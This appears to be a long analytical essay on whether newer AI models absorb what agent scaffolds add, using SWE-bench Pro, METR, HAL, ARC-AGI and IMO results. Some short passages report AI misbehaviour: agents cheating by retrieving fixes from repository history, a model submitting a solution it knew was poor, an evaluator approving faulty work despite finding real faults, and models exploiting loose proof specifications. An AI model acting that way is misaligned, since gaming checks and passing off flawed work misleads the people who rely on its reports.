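OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has tested models on SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold whose only tool is a terminal. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also reports results for some OpenAI models in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI sells with them.

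| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 0.60 |

Codex's advantage over a bare terminal shrank from 25 points for the older GPT-5 to about 4 for a newer model in the same family. Scores on this benchmark are near 50%, which leaves plenty of room for a scaffold to help, so a ceiling can't explain the drop. This is better evidence that models absorb scaffolding gains than anything from SWE-bench Verified, although the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 still gained a lot from Codex.

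Anthropic's models seemed to need no special scaffold here. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, almost exactly what Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

Another possible explanation for the OpenAI results is that GPT-5 had learned to use the kind of tools Codex provides and worked less well with a bare terminal. Its successor would then have closed the gap by learning to use terminals better, without taking over any planning or checking from Codex. That would still make it less dependent on its scaffold, but it isn't what people usually mean when they say that models absorb scaffolds.

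CAIS also hid each project's saved history and blocked access to GitHub to stop its agents from cheating. A model with free use of a terminal can sometimes find the real fix in that history or download the repaired version. Tests of plain scaffolds without these precautions may overstate how good bare models are.

METR has made a similar comparison using its own tasks, most of which are longer. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Critics had suggested that METR was underestimating models by using general scaffolds instead of products such as Claude Code and Codex, which their developers had worked hard to improve. In February 2026, METR tested this with two models (METR, 2026). It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a more complex METR scaffold in which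 one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about half, as expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit barely changed its result. Earlier METR tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also found no major improvement.

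One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that both products are designed for a person to be watching. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR also noted that its versions of the two products were imperfect, and that the specialised GPT-5-Codex model might have made better use of Codex.

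METR and CAIS both found that Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain loop as in its developer's own scaffold. For GPT-5, Codex added 25 points in CAIS's test and nothing in METR's, probably because METR compared it with Triframe, which is far from minimal. In METR's preliminary runs, GPT-5 did worse in plain ReAct. GPT-5 seems to have needed a good scaffold, but Codex and Triframe worked about equally well despite being quite different.

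### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

These tests compare a few scaffolds on programming tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, covers a wider range of tasks, including web browsing, customer service and scientific work, and records what each run cost. In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used its data to estimate how much scaffolds matter for 18 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. On each of the eight benchmarks they used, models typically ran in both a specialist scaffold built for that benchmark and HAL's generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action, even searching the web, by writing Python code.

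Most of the specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, and some had an even bigger effect on cost. In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist to a specialist gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues had found elsewhere that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so the switch was worth roughly two years of progress. If a capability level is defined by cost as well as score, a new scaffold can therefore set a record without solving any more tasks, and a later bare model has to match both the price and the score.

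They then asked whether scaffolds or models explained more of the differences in performance. In simplified form their regression was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = benchmark + β · ln(cost) + scaffold or model + error,

where p is accuracy and each benchmark, scaffold and model has its own constant. Benchmark and cost alone explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffolds improved the fit more than adding the models did.

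That ranking depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were compared. All 18 models were strong, which limits how much of the variation in results the choice of model could explain. Most of the specialist scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the analysis largely compares them with one unusual generalist. If the generalist is poor, scaffolds will look important. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline and that the specialists may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They describe the work as a first pass, in which Claude Opus analyzed the data under their guidance.

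Other researchers got different results. Rodionov summarises Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues ran five models in five general-purpose agent designs on six benchmarks, without customising the designs for each benchmark. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the design. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared coding scaffolds on two models and found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens used per solved task. Success rates for the same model differed by at most eight points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. At least for programming, the choice of scaffold seems to affect token use much more than the success rate.

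The HAL analysis is more convincing as evidence that the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist research scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate and others worse. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent lowered some models' scores. But a self-debugging scaffold for scientific programming helped every model tested. On most benchmarks, changing the scaffold noticeably changed how the models ranked.

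The data don't show whether models absorb scaffolding gains over time. Gundlach and colleagues state that they have too few results from different dates to tell whether scaffolds have improved or how much room for improvement is left. Researchers would need to run a fixed set of scaffolds on each new model for several years, using tests hard enough that scores stay below the maximum.

### Models trained inside their own scaffold

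A result on CORE-Bench, one of the HAL benchmarks, made the organisers rethink their leaderboard. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce specific results from a scientific paper, given the paper's code and data. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor of the HAL team reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. The team then corrected some grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The table shows the scores before this correction.

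| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 0.6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | −0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 1.6 |

The benchmark has only about 45 tasks, so the drop for Opus 4.1 comes to about four tasks and could be chance. The gap for Opus 4.5 is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower than Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but about 36 points higher with Claude Code.

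Kapoor suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, the scaffold began to hurt performance once models had absorbed its benefits, much as worked examples hurt o1-preview's performance.

METR's result slightly favours the second explanation, that CORE-Agent's way of working suits Opus 4.5 badly. CORE-Agent uses the same software library as HAL's generalist and isn't a minimal scaffold. If Opus 4.5 depended on Claude Code in particular, it should have done noticeably worse in METR's ReAct loop, and it didn't. The tasks were different, though, so this is only weak evidence.

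Tuning is still plausible. Cursor and Cognition have said they train models inside their own scaffolds, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while rewriting Claude Code to suit Claude. They say they can't tell from their data whether Anthropic already benefits from this.

Training of this kind confounds the test of absorption that measures whether a scaffold adds less to a newer model. Suppose a developer trains a model to plan its own work, entirely inside one scaffold. The model now does something the scaffold used to do, but it may also have come to rely on that scaffold's tools, file formats and conventions. If so, it performs worse in an unfamiliar plain loop, which lowers its bare score and raises the scaffold's measured gain. An experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model had absorbed nothing.

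Even a minimal scaffold involves choices that suit some models better than others. Epoch AI's simple loop includes one editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's, because these have become common standards. Trying a bare model in several plain scaffolds and taking the best score would give a fairer estimate of its ability. Gundlach and colleagues recommend doing this with scaffolds in general when the aim is to measure the most a system can do.

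Joint training could also slow competitors' efforts to catch up. Anyone can copy a good general scaffold, and it will probably help their model too, but a scaffold that works well only with the model trained inside it is much less useful to a rival. Kapoor expects model developers to gain an advantage over independent scaffold builders, who can't retrain the model and have to adjust their products with each release.

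### Will scaffolds become redundant?

The best-known argument that new models make scaffolding redundant comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In Y Combinator's February 2026 interview, *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he said that scaffolding can improve performance by perhaps 10–20% before the next model wipes out the gain. A company can build the scaffold and then rebuild it, or wait a few months and get the improvement from the next model. He advised developers to treat any scaffolding as technical debt, meaning work that will have to be redone. According to Versolexis's transcript, he also said that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old.

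Anthropic's engineers have described removing several parts of their scaffolds. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the context resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed as "dead weight" by Opus 4.5. In July 2026, the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that the scaffold gives the model) for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

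That number alone can't show absorption, because some of those instructions may never have helped any model. To find out, Anthropic would have to give an older model the shortened prompt and see whether its scores fell. The context resets are a better example because the engineers had seen the older model fail without them.

Cherny's rule of thumb is also hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's series. If each new model wiped out the previous scaffold's gain, the newest bare models would have matched the previous generation's best agents, and up to late 2025 they hadn't. The two claims may concern different things, since Cherny was talking about whether to build a typical product feature, while the institute tracked the best scaffold anyone had come up with. Cherny also admitted in the interview that his forecasts for particular features have had mixed success. A year earlier,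 he would have predicted that the terminal version of Claude Code would last three months.

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. They think developers will use more computing power to design scaffolds and use larger teams of models on longer tasks. They consider it possible but less likely that future models will build whatever tools they need as they go. Their forecast is an opinion and doesn't follow from the HAL data, but Rodionov's experiments give it some support. In October 2026, hand-written control procedures still helped GPT-5.6-sol on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, though the model used more tokens with them.

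The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a large gap between the best scaffold and a plain loop could persist even if every part of a scaffold became obsolete within six months, as long as engineers kept finding new parts to add. Anthropic designed its Managed Agents service for this kind of turnover. The service keeps the session record and the environment where code runs separate from the scaffold, so engineers can replace the scaffold without disturbing either. Cherny himself described Anthropic's use of groups of agents, each starting with a clean context window, as a way to get more capability from the same model.

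The most detailed account of how this works in practice comes from Prithvi Rajasekaran, the Anthropic engineer whose scaffold has a planner, a generator and an evaluator. He first cut too much at once and lost performance, so he then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.5, most of his projects were at the limit of what the model could build alone, and the evaluator caught significant bugs throughout the builds. Opus 4.6 could handle many of those projects unaided, which made the evaluator a waste of money on them, though it remained useful on harder ones. When he asked for a browser-based music production program, the scaffold ran for about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users couldn't move clips along the timeline.

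The evaluator took several rounds of work because Claude, left to its own judgement, would identify a real fault and then justify approving the program anyway. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. By July 2026 Cherny was also stressing verification, in an interview quoted by Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude App* (2026). He said that the skill now lies in giving Claude a task that seems slightly too hard, along with a way to verify its work as it goes, and called verification probably the most important thing that people get wrong.

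## ARC-AGI-2 puzzles: a verification loop overtaken and rebuilt

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured grids, come with some of the answers, which makes it easier for a model to check its own work. In late 2025 the start-up Poetiq used those answers in a verification loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and set a record. OpenAI's next model nearly matched that record within a week without a scaffold, but by February 2026 new scaffolds were ahead again.

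### How a program can check a rule

Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten values. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one.

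At least two human testers solved each puzzle, but a forum essay, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates that the average tester solved at most 53% of the puzzles used for official scores. Those are 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which the nonprofit ARC Prize sends to AI companies' models but doesn't publish. Scaffold builders usually report scores on another 120 evaluation puzzles, which are public.

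Write the example pairs as (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), and a candidate rule as a computer program f. The rule fits if

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to k.

A computer can test this almost instantly without knowing the puzzle's answer. But a rule can fit every example and still be wrong. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a puzzle in which all three examples have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. In one of the test grids, the line is green and the pattern is on its right. A program that looks for a red line fits all three examples but fails on that test grid.

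### Poetiq's loop

Poetiq's scaffold prompts the model to write a program for the rule behind the examples. It runs the program on the example inputs, compares the results with the correct grids, and returns any errors to the model, which revises the program. This repeats until the program reproduces the examples or the scaffold stops. Since a program that passes may still be wrong, the scaffold submits the answers that most of the candidate programs agree on.

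ARC Prize (2025) verified the result in early December. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone, at $0.81 a task, and 54% in Poetiq's loop, at about $31 a task. The loop added 23 points, or 0.96 in log-odds, for 38 times the price. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* says the scaffold stops early and needs fewer than two requests per problem on average. The configuration that set the record almost certainly needed more, given its cost.

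The fairest comparison would have been a vote among 38 runs of bare Gemini 3 Pro, which would have cost the same as Poetiq's loop. The closest available comparison is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends more computation on each answer and scored 45% at $77.16. Poetiq's loop scored higher for less than half the price, so its gain probably came from more than extra computation.

ARC Prize expected general improvements of this kind to move "behind the API" of commercial systems, meaning into the service that customers call. It expected the best results on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and checking added outside the model. The first forecast would hold whether a company trained its model to do the loop's work or ran a loop on its own servers and included that in the price, and customers would see only the answer and the bill in either case.

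A model without a scaffold had overtaken a scaffolded one once before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a scaffold by Jeremy Berman, dated 16 September 2025, that scored 29.4% by drafting and improving written instructions instead of code. Its total cost works out to about $30 a task. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro, without a scaffold, scored two puzzles higher for less than a dollar a task.

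### Six days or two months

The table gives scores on the semi-private puzzles. "Loop" marks a system with an outside scaffold.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | about $31 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | — |
| By early February 2026 | GPT-5.2 in a loop | 72.9% | over $30 |
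| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | about $3 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, new version | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | under $2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | — |

*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* estimates the Opus 4.6 price and puts the GPT-5.2 loop at roughly 11 times that cost. The GPT-5.4 figures come from AIgazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings*. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, bare models went on to score 89.2% in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), 95.0% in September (GPT-6) and 95.8% in November (GPT-6.2).

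Poetiq's record was the highest by accuracy alone for six days, until GPT-5.2 Pro beat it by 0.2 points, which is less than one puzzle. Six days is also the absorption time if GPT-5.2 Pro counts as a bare model. That is unclear, because it is a premium version that uses more computation on each answer, and outsiders can't see how much of that happens in a single chain of thought. If it doesn't count, the absorption time is two months, because the first standard model in the table to pass 54% is Opus 4.6.

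A cost limit can only lengthen these times, because it disqualifies some challengers. If the capability level is 54% for no more than $31 a task, the limit disqualifies neither GPT-5.2 nor Opus 4.6, so the absorption time for a standard model is still two months. But GPT-5.2 came within about one puzzle of Poetiq's score at a sixteenth of the price. Few customers would pay the difference, so the record had lost most of its practical value after six days.

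Models also overtook the next record, set by the loop around GPT-5.2. That loop led Opus 4.6 by less than four points and cost 11 times as much. Deep Think beat the loop on both accuracy and price in February, and the standard GPT-5.4 did the same in March for under $2.

Chinese developers took longer to match Poetiq's 54%, but at most a little over seven months, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60.4% in July 2026.

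### What scaffolds added to newer models

Loops still added substantially to the scores of GPT-5.2 and its successors, though they should have added much less if training had already built the loop into those models. The verified loop raised GPT-5.2's score by nearly as much as Poetiq's had raised Gemini 3 Pro's. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that Poetiq's own version with GPT-5.2 reached 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025, for under $8 a task.

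Imbue then tried one scaffold on three models. The scaffold keeps a collection of candidate programs for each puzzle, picks the more promising ones, and prompts the model to change or combine them, for up to 16 rounds. A program's score depends mostly on how well it reproduces the examples, with small contributions from a model's judgement of whether the rule would carry over to the test grid and from the simplicity of the code.

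| Model | Puzzles | Bare | Scaffolded | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Poetiq) | semi-private | 31% | 54% | 23 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2 (verified loop) | semi-private | 52.9% | 72.9% | 20 | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Imbue) | public | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Imbue) | public | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | 1.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Imbue) | public | 88.1% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 0.96 |

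The scaffolding gain for Google's Pro models fell from 23 percentage points in December to 7 in February, but in log-odds it was 0.96 both times. The exact match is luck, because the scaffolds and puzzle sets differ and Imbue's seven points amount to about eight puzzles. Even so, Imbue's explanation that gains shrink as scores near the maximum accounts for the whole drop. Imbue's scaffold removed more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors.

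One comparison does favour absorption. Symbolica (2026) gained 20 points with a scaffold on Opus 4.5 and 10 points with the same scaffold on GPT-5.2. If the two models started near their verified scores of 37.6% and 52.9%, the gains were roughly 0.8 and 0.4 in log-odds. But the models come from rival companies and differ in much more than how well they check their work.

The highest scaffolded score came from Confluence Labs, which reported in February 2026 that its program-writing system scored 97.9% on the public puzzles at $11.77 a task. No bare model has a verified score that high. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that model's result on each public puzzle, which allows the fairest comparison. At its highest reasoning setting, bare Opus 5 solved all but a handful of the 120 puzzles in July 2026, roughly matching Imbue's result within five months but falling short of Confluence's.

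ARC Prize's rules make it hard to keep comparing scaffolds with bare models. Under its testing policy, a model gets a puzzle and returns a grid, with no scaffold and no tools. Scaffolds go on a separate community leaderboard, and ARC Prize checks only exceptional ones. When Imbue submitted its system for the semi-private test, ARC Prize had paused new community evaluations. Bare models therefore lead the verified table partly because it includes few recent scaffolds.

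### Internal checking, familiar puzzles and ordinary progress

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to Poetiq, which announced its first results only three weeks before the model came out. But developers could have learned from a similar approach long before that. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle and scored 43.0% on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

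Reasoning models also do similar checking without a scaffold. Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 starting to verify a point at row 9, column 15, and in another excerpt looking for alternatives because its solution might not meet all the puzzle's constraints. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. Training on checkable answers could well produce this habit. But a model without a scaffold has to trace the grid in words, and a large grid has 900 cells, whereas a scaffold runs the program and gets an exact result. That may be why scaffolds kept helping models that already checked their own answers.

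Some of the loop's steps matter less than they appear to. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode switched off, so the scaffold had to supply the step-by-step reasoning. The model solved 15.5% of the 400 public puzzles in one go and 30% when a prompt made it reason in set steps. The next version solved 57.5% by having five copies of the model describe the pattern independently and another copy turn their descriptions into programs and test them on the examples.

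Moghe and Chin then found that removing the feedback on errors lowered the score by only 0.75 points, while removing the program-writer's scratchpad for reasoning lowered it by 5.75. Letting the scaffold send out new copies to look for a different pattern after a failure helped more, raising the score to 67.25%. Error feedback does little for a model that has picked the wrong idea and only patches the program. Reasoning training already supplies a scratchpad, so that part of a scaffold is the easiest for a newer model to do without.

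Familiarity with the puzzles is another possible cause. ARC Prize noticed Deep Think referring to cells with the value 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt didn't mention colours or ARC, so the model must have learned them in training. ARC Prize believes models now overfit to this type of puzzle because the public and private sets are so similar. It could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose.

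General progress alone doesn't easily explain GPT-5.2's gain on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a score of 52.9%, against 17.6% for GPT-5.1, a rise of 1.7 in log-odds. Scores on the same page rose by only 0.5 in log-odds on the graduate-level science test GPQA, 0.4 on the first three tiers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and 0.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Something helped with the ARC puzzles in particular, perhaps ARC-like training data, or longer reasoning if careful checking helps more on these puzzles than on the other tests.

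Bare models soon matched the loop's score, but the loop was still useful. Although the models may have learned to do some of the checking themselves, the gains from scaffolding GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make it unlikely that they had learned most of what a good scaffold does on these puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the median person who finished the level.

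At launch, the official leaderboard excluded custom scaffolds in order to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the engineers around it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

General scaffolds could do better than that. On launch day, Symbolica reported a score of 36.1% for Opus 4.6 in its scaffold, at a cost of $1,005. The model without a scaffold scored 0.25% at a cost of $8,900.

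| Date (2026) | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Opus 4.6, bare | public | 0.25% |
| 25 March | Opus 4.6 in Symbolica's scaffold | public | 36.1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6, bare | semi-private | 7.8% |
| 15 July | Rodionov's scaffold | public | 99.0% |
| 24 July | Opus 5, bare | semi-private | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, minimal scaffold | semi-private | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context features | semi-private | 99.9% |
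| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | semi-private | 100% |

The public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so the scaffolds' scores in the table are, if anything, too low for a fair comparison. ARC Prize allows for a difference of up to 15 points. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is 26.6 points above Symbolica's 36.1%, so the absorption time is a little over five months. That is longer than Poetiq's loop lasted, although the models competing with Symbolica's scaffold started near zero.

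The last stage depends on what counts as a scaffold. After Opus 5 took the lead in July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol could reach 38.3% with two settings that ARC Prize's test didn't use. One preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other shortened its history as the conversation grew. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting that companies might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

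ARC Prize now runs two versions of the test. The Standard version gives every model the same minimal scaffold and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter version adds the developer's own features for managing context. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard version.

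The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in discounting the 99.9% because of the difference. The adapter contains no strategy for the games and no tools for writing code, and the best run with it cost less than the best run without it. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work much of it out again, so the Standard score partly measures how well the model takes notes. But the adapter still does some of the work outside the model's weights, so 62.7% is the figure to use under the strict definition of a bare model. The leaderboard's main entry for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, so the later scores near 100% may depend on similar features.

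The evidence that a model took over what scaffolds used to organise is stronger here than on ARC-AGI-2. Rodionov's scaffold had an agent build a working model of each game in Python, test it, and plan with it. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the Standard version, using its own compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that allows code, it wrote its own map readers, simulators and planners for each game. For a maze patrolled by guards, it started with a route-finding program and added others for combat and predicting the patrols.

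As on ARC-AGI-2, scaffolds started far ahead and bare models then closed most of the gap. Scaffolds can't retake the lead this time, because no one can beat a score of 100%. They could still compete on cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while Rodionov reported 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400.

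## Olympiad proofs: a verification loop and the models trained after it

The scaffolds for ARC puzzles could test a rule against worked examples, but a proof comes with none, so a verification loop has to rely on a model's judgement of whether each step holds. In July 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built such a loop and raised an ordinary commercial model from below a bronze medal to gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A model without a scaffold got full marks on the 2026 IMO.

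### Why a proof is hard to check

The IMO sets school students six problems over two days, each worth 7 points. A program can mark the AIME, the contest DeepSeek used to test R1-Zero, because every answer is a number. An IMO solution is an argument, and many problems state the conclusion and ask for a proof, so the grader has to read every line and decide whether it follows from the ones before. Choosing between marks also takes judgement. The guidelines in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) allow 6 points for a solution with small gaps in logic, but not for a sketchy argument.

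Models that did well on problems with numerical answers did poorly on proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested leading models on that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the best scored under 25%. Common faults included flawed logic and unjustified assumptions. *MathArena* (2025) points out that a model can get a number right by recognising a pattern or trying every case. Training that rewards only the number also rewards those shortcuts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, add that models trained this way often approve proofs with obvious errors. That is a serious problem for a loop that relies on the model to find its own mistakes.

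One way around this is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks each step. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaProof, part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO. Exact checking also makes scaffolds easier to build. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a scaffold that split proofs about software into smaller goals and used Lean's error messages to repair them. It raised a fixed model's success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. But someone first has to translate the problem into the formal language, and in another of Tan's experiments, models learned to exploit specifications that were too loose. Huang and Yang worked with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

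### Huang and Yang's loop

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses one model in every role, with no tools or web search. The model first writes a solution. Its prompt prioritises rigour over reaching an answer and asks for a partial result if the model can't find a complete proof. Most first drafts are poor.

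Next, the model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and on IMO problems it almost always used them all. The review is a second request, so the model gets up to 32,768 more.

A new request then asks the model to grade the proof, finding faults without fixing them. The model's report sorts the faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the claim may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. Inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, for example, is a critical error. After a critical error, the model skips everything that depends on the bad step but still checks any independent parts. After a gap, it assumes the claim is true and keeps checking. An optional further request asks the model to review the report and delete mistaken complaints.

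The model then revises the proof and the grader checks it again. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if the grader keeps finding critical errors or major gaps.

Requiring a proof to pass five checks makes a fatal error less likely to get through. If a single check misses the error with probability q, and the checks are independent, all five miss it with probability q⁵, or about 1 in 3,000 for q = 0.2. The rule also makes it harder for sound proofs to pass, since a grader that raises a false alarm one time in ten will pass a sound proof five times in a row only 59% of the time. Huang and Yang didn't measure either error rate, though they report that the grader seldom missed critical errors. The independence assumption is doubtful because the same model does all five checks and may miss the same error each time.

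Each of three models solved five of the six problems using the loop. The baseline comes from MathArena, which tests models on new competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best one for human graders.

| Model | Best of 32 | In the loop | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% | 54.1 | 2.6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% | 64.3 | 3.1 |
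| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% | 47.6 | 2.3 |

In log-odds, these gains are more than twice what Poetiq's loop added to Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Huang and Yang could rerun the loop until it produced an acceptable proof, and the test had only six problems. More convincing evidence comes from MathArena, which independently ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, held after the code came out. The model scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human contestants, and 94.5% in the loop, which would have placed it 3rd. The gain of 2.5 in log-odds is almost the same as on the IMO.

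In the first versions of the study, Huang and Yang tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it hints on two of the five problems, suggesting induction for one and coordinates for the other. They later solved both without hints, though this took more computation, and had added Grok-4 and GPT-5 by 1 October. None of the three models solved Problem 6, a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles.

### The gold medals of July 2025

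OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced their results that same month. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that both systems solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42. Of 630 human contestants, 67 won gold. Huang and Yang's loop therefore never held the record alone, but it showed that models already on sale could reach the same level.

Google's entry was a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. Google said it also gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions and some general tips on IMO problems, in an announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI described its entry as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model that used no tools, and had former IMO medallists grade the proofs. It credited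 reinforcement learning and more computation per problem, but didn't publish how the system organised that computation. It is therefore unclear whether either result came from a model without scaffolding.

Customers couldn't use either system. OpenAI said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, which came out in August, scored only 38.1% with 32 tries. Google also began selling a Deep Think mode in August, but it was a faster version that reached only bronze level in Google's own tests.

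Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* argued that released models had already shown much of the ability needed, and that Deep Think had realised this potential. Huang and Yang's results support this view. Part of what the released models lacked was enough tokens to reason with, which a developer can provide by raising the token limit and training the model to use the extra tokens.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding honest self-assessment

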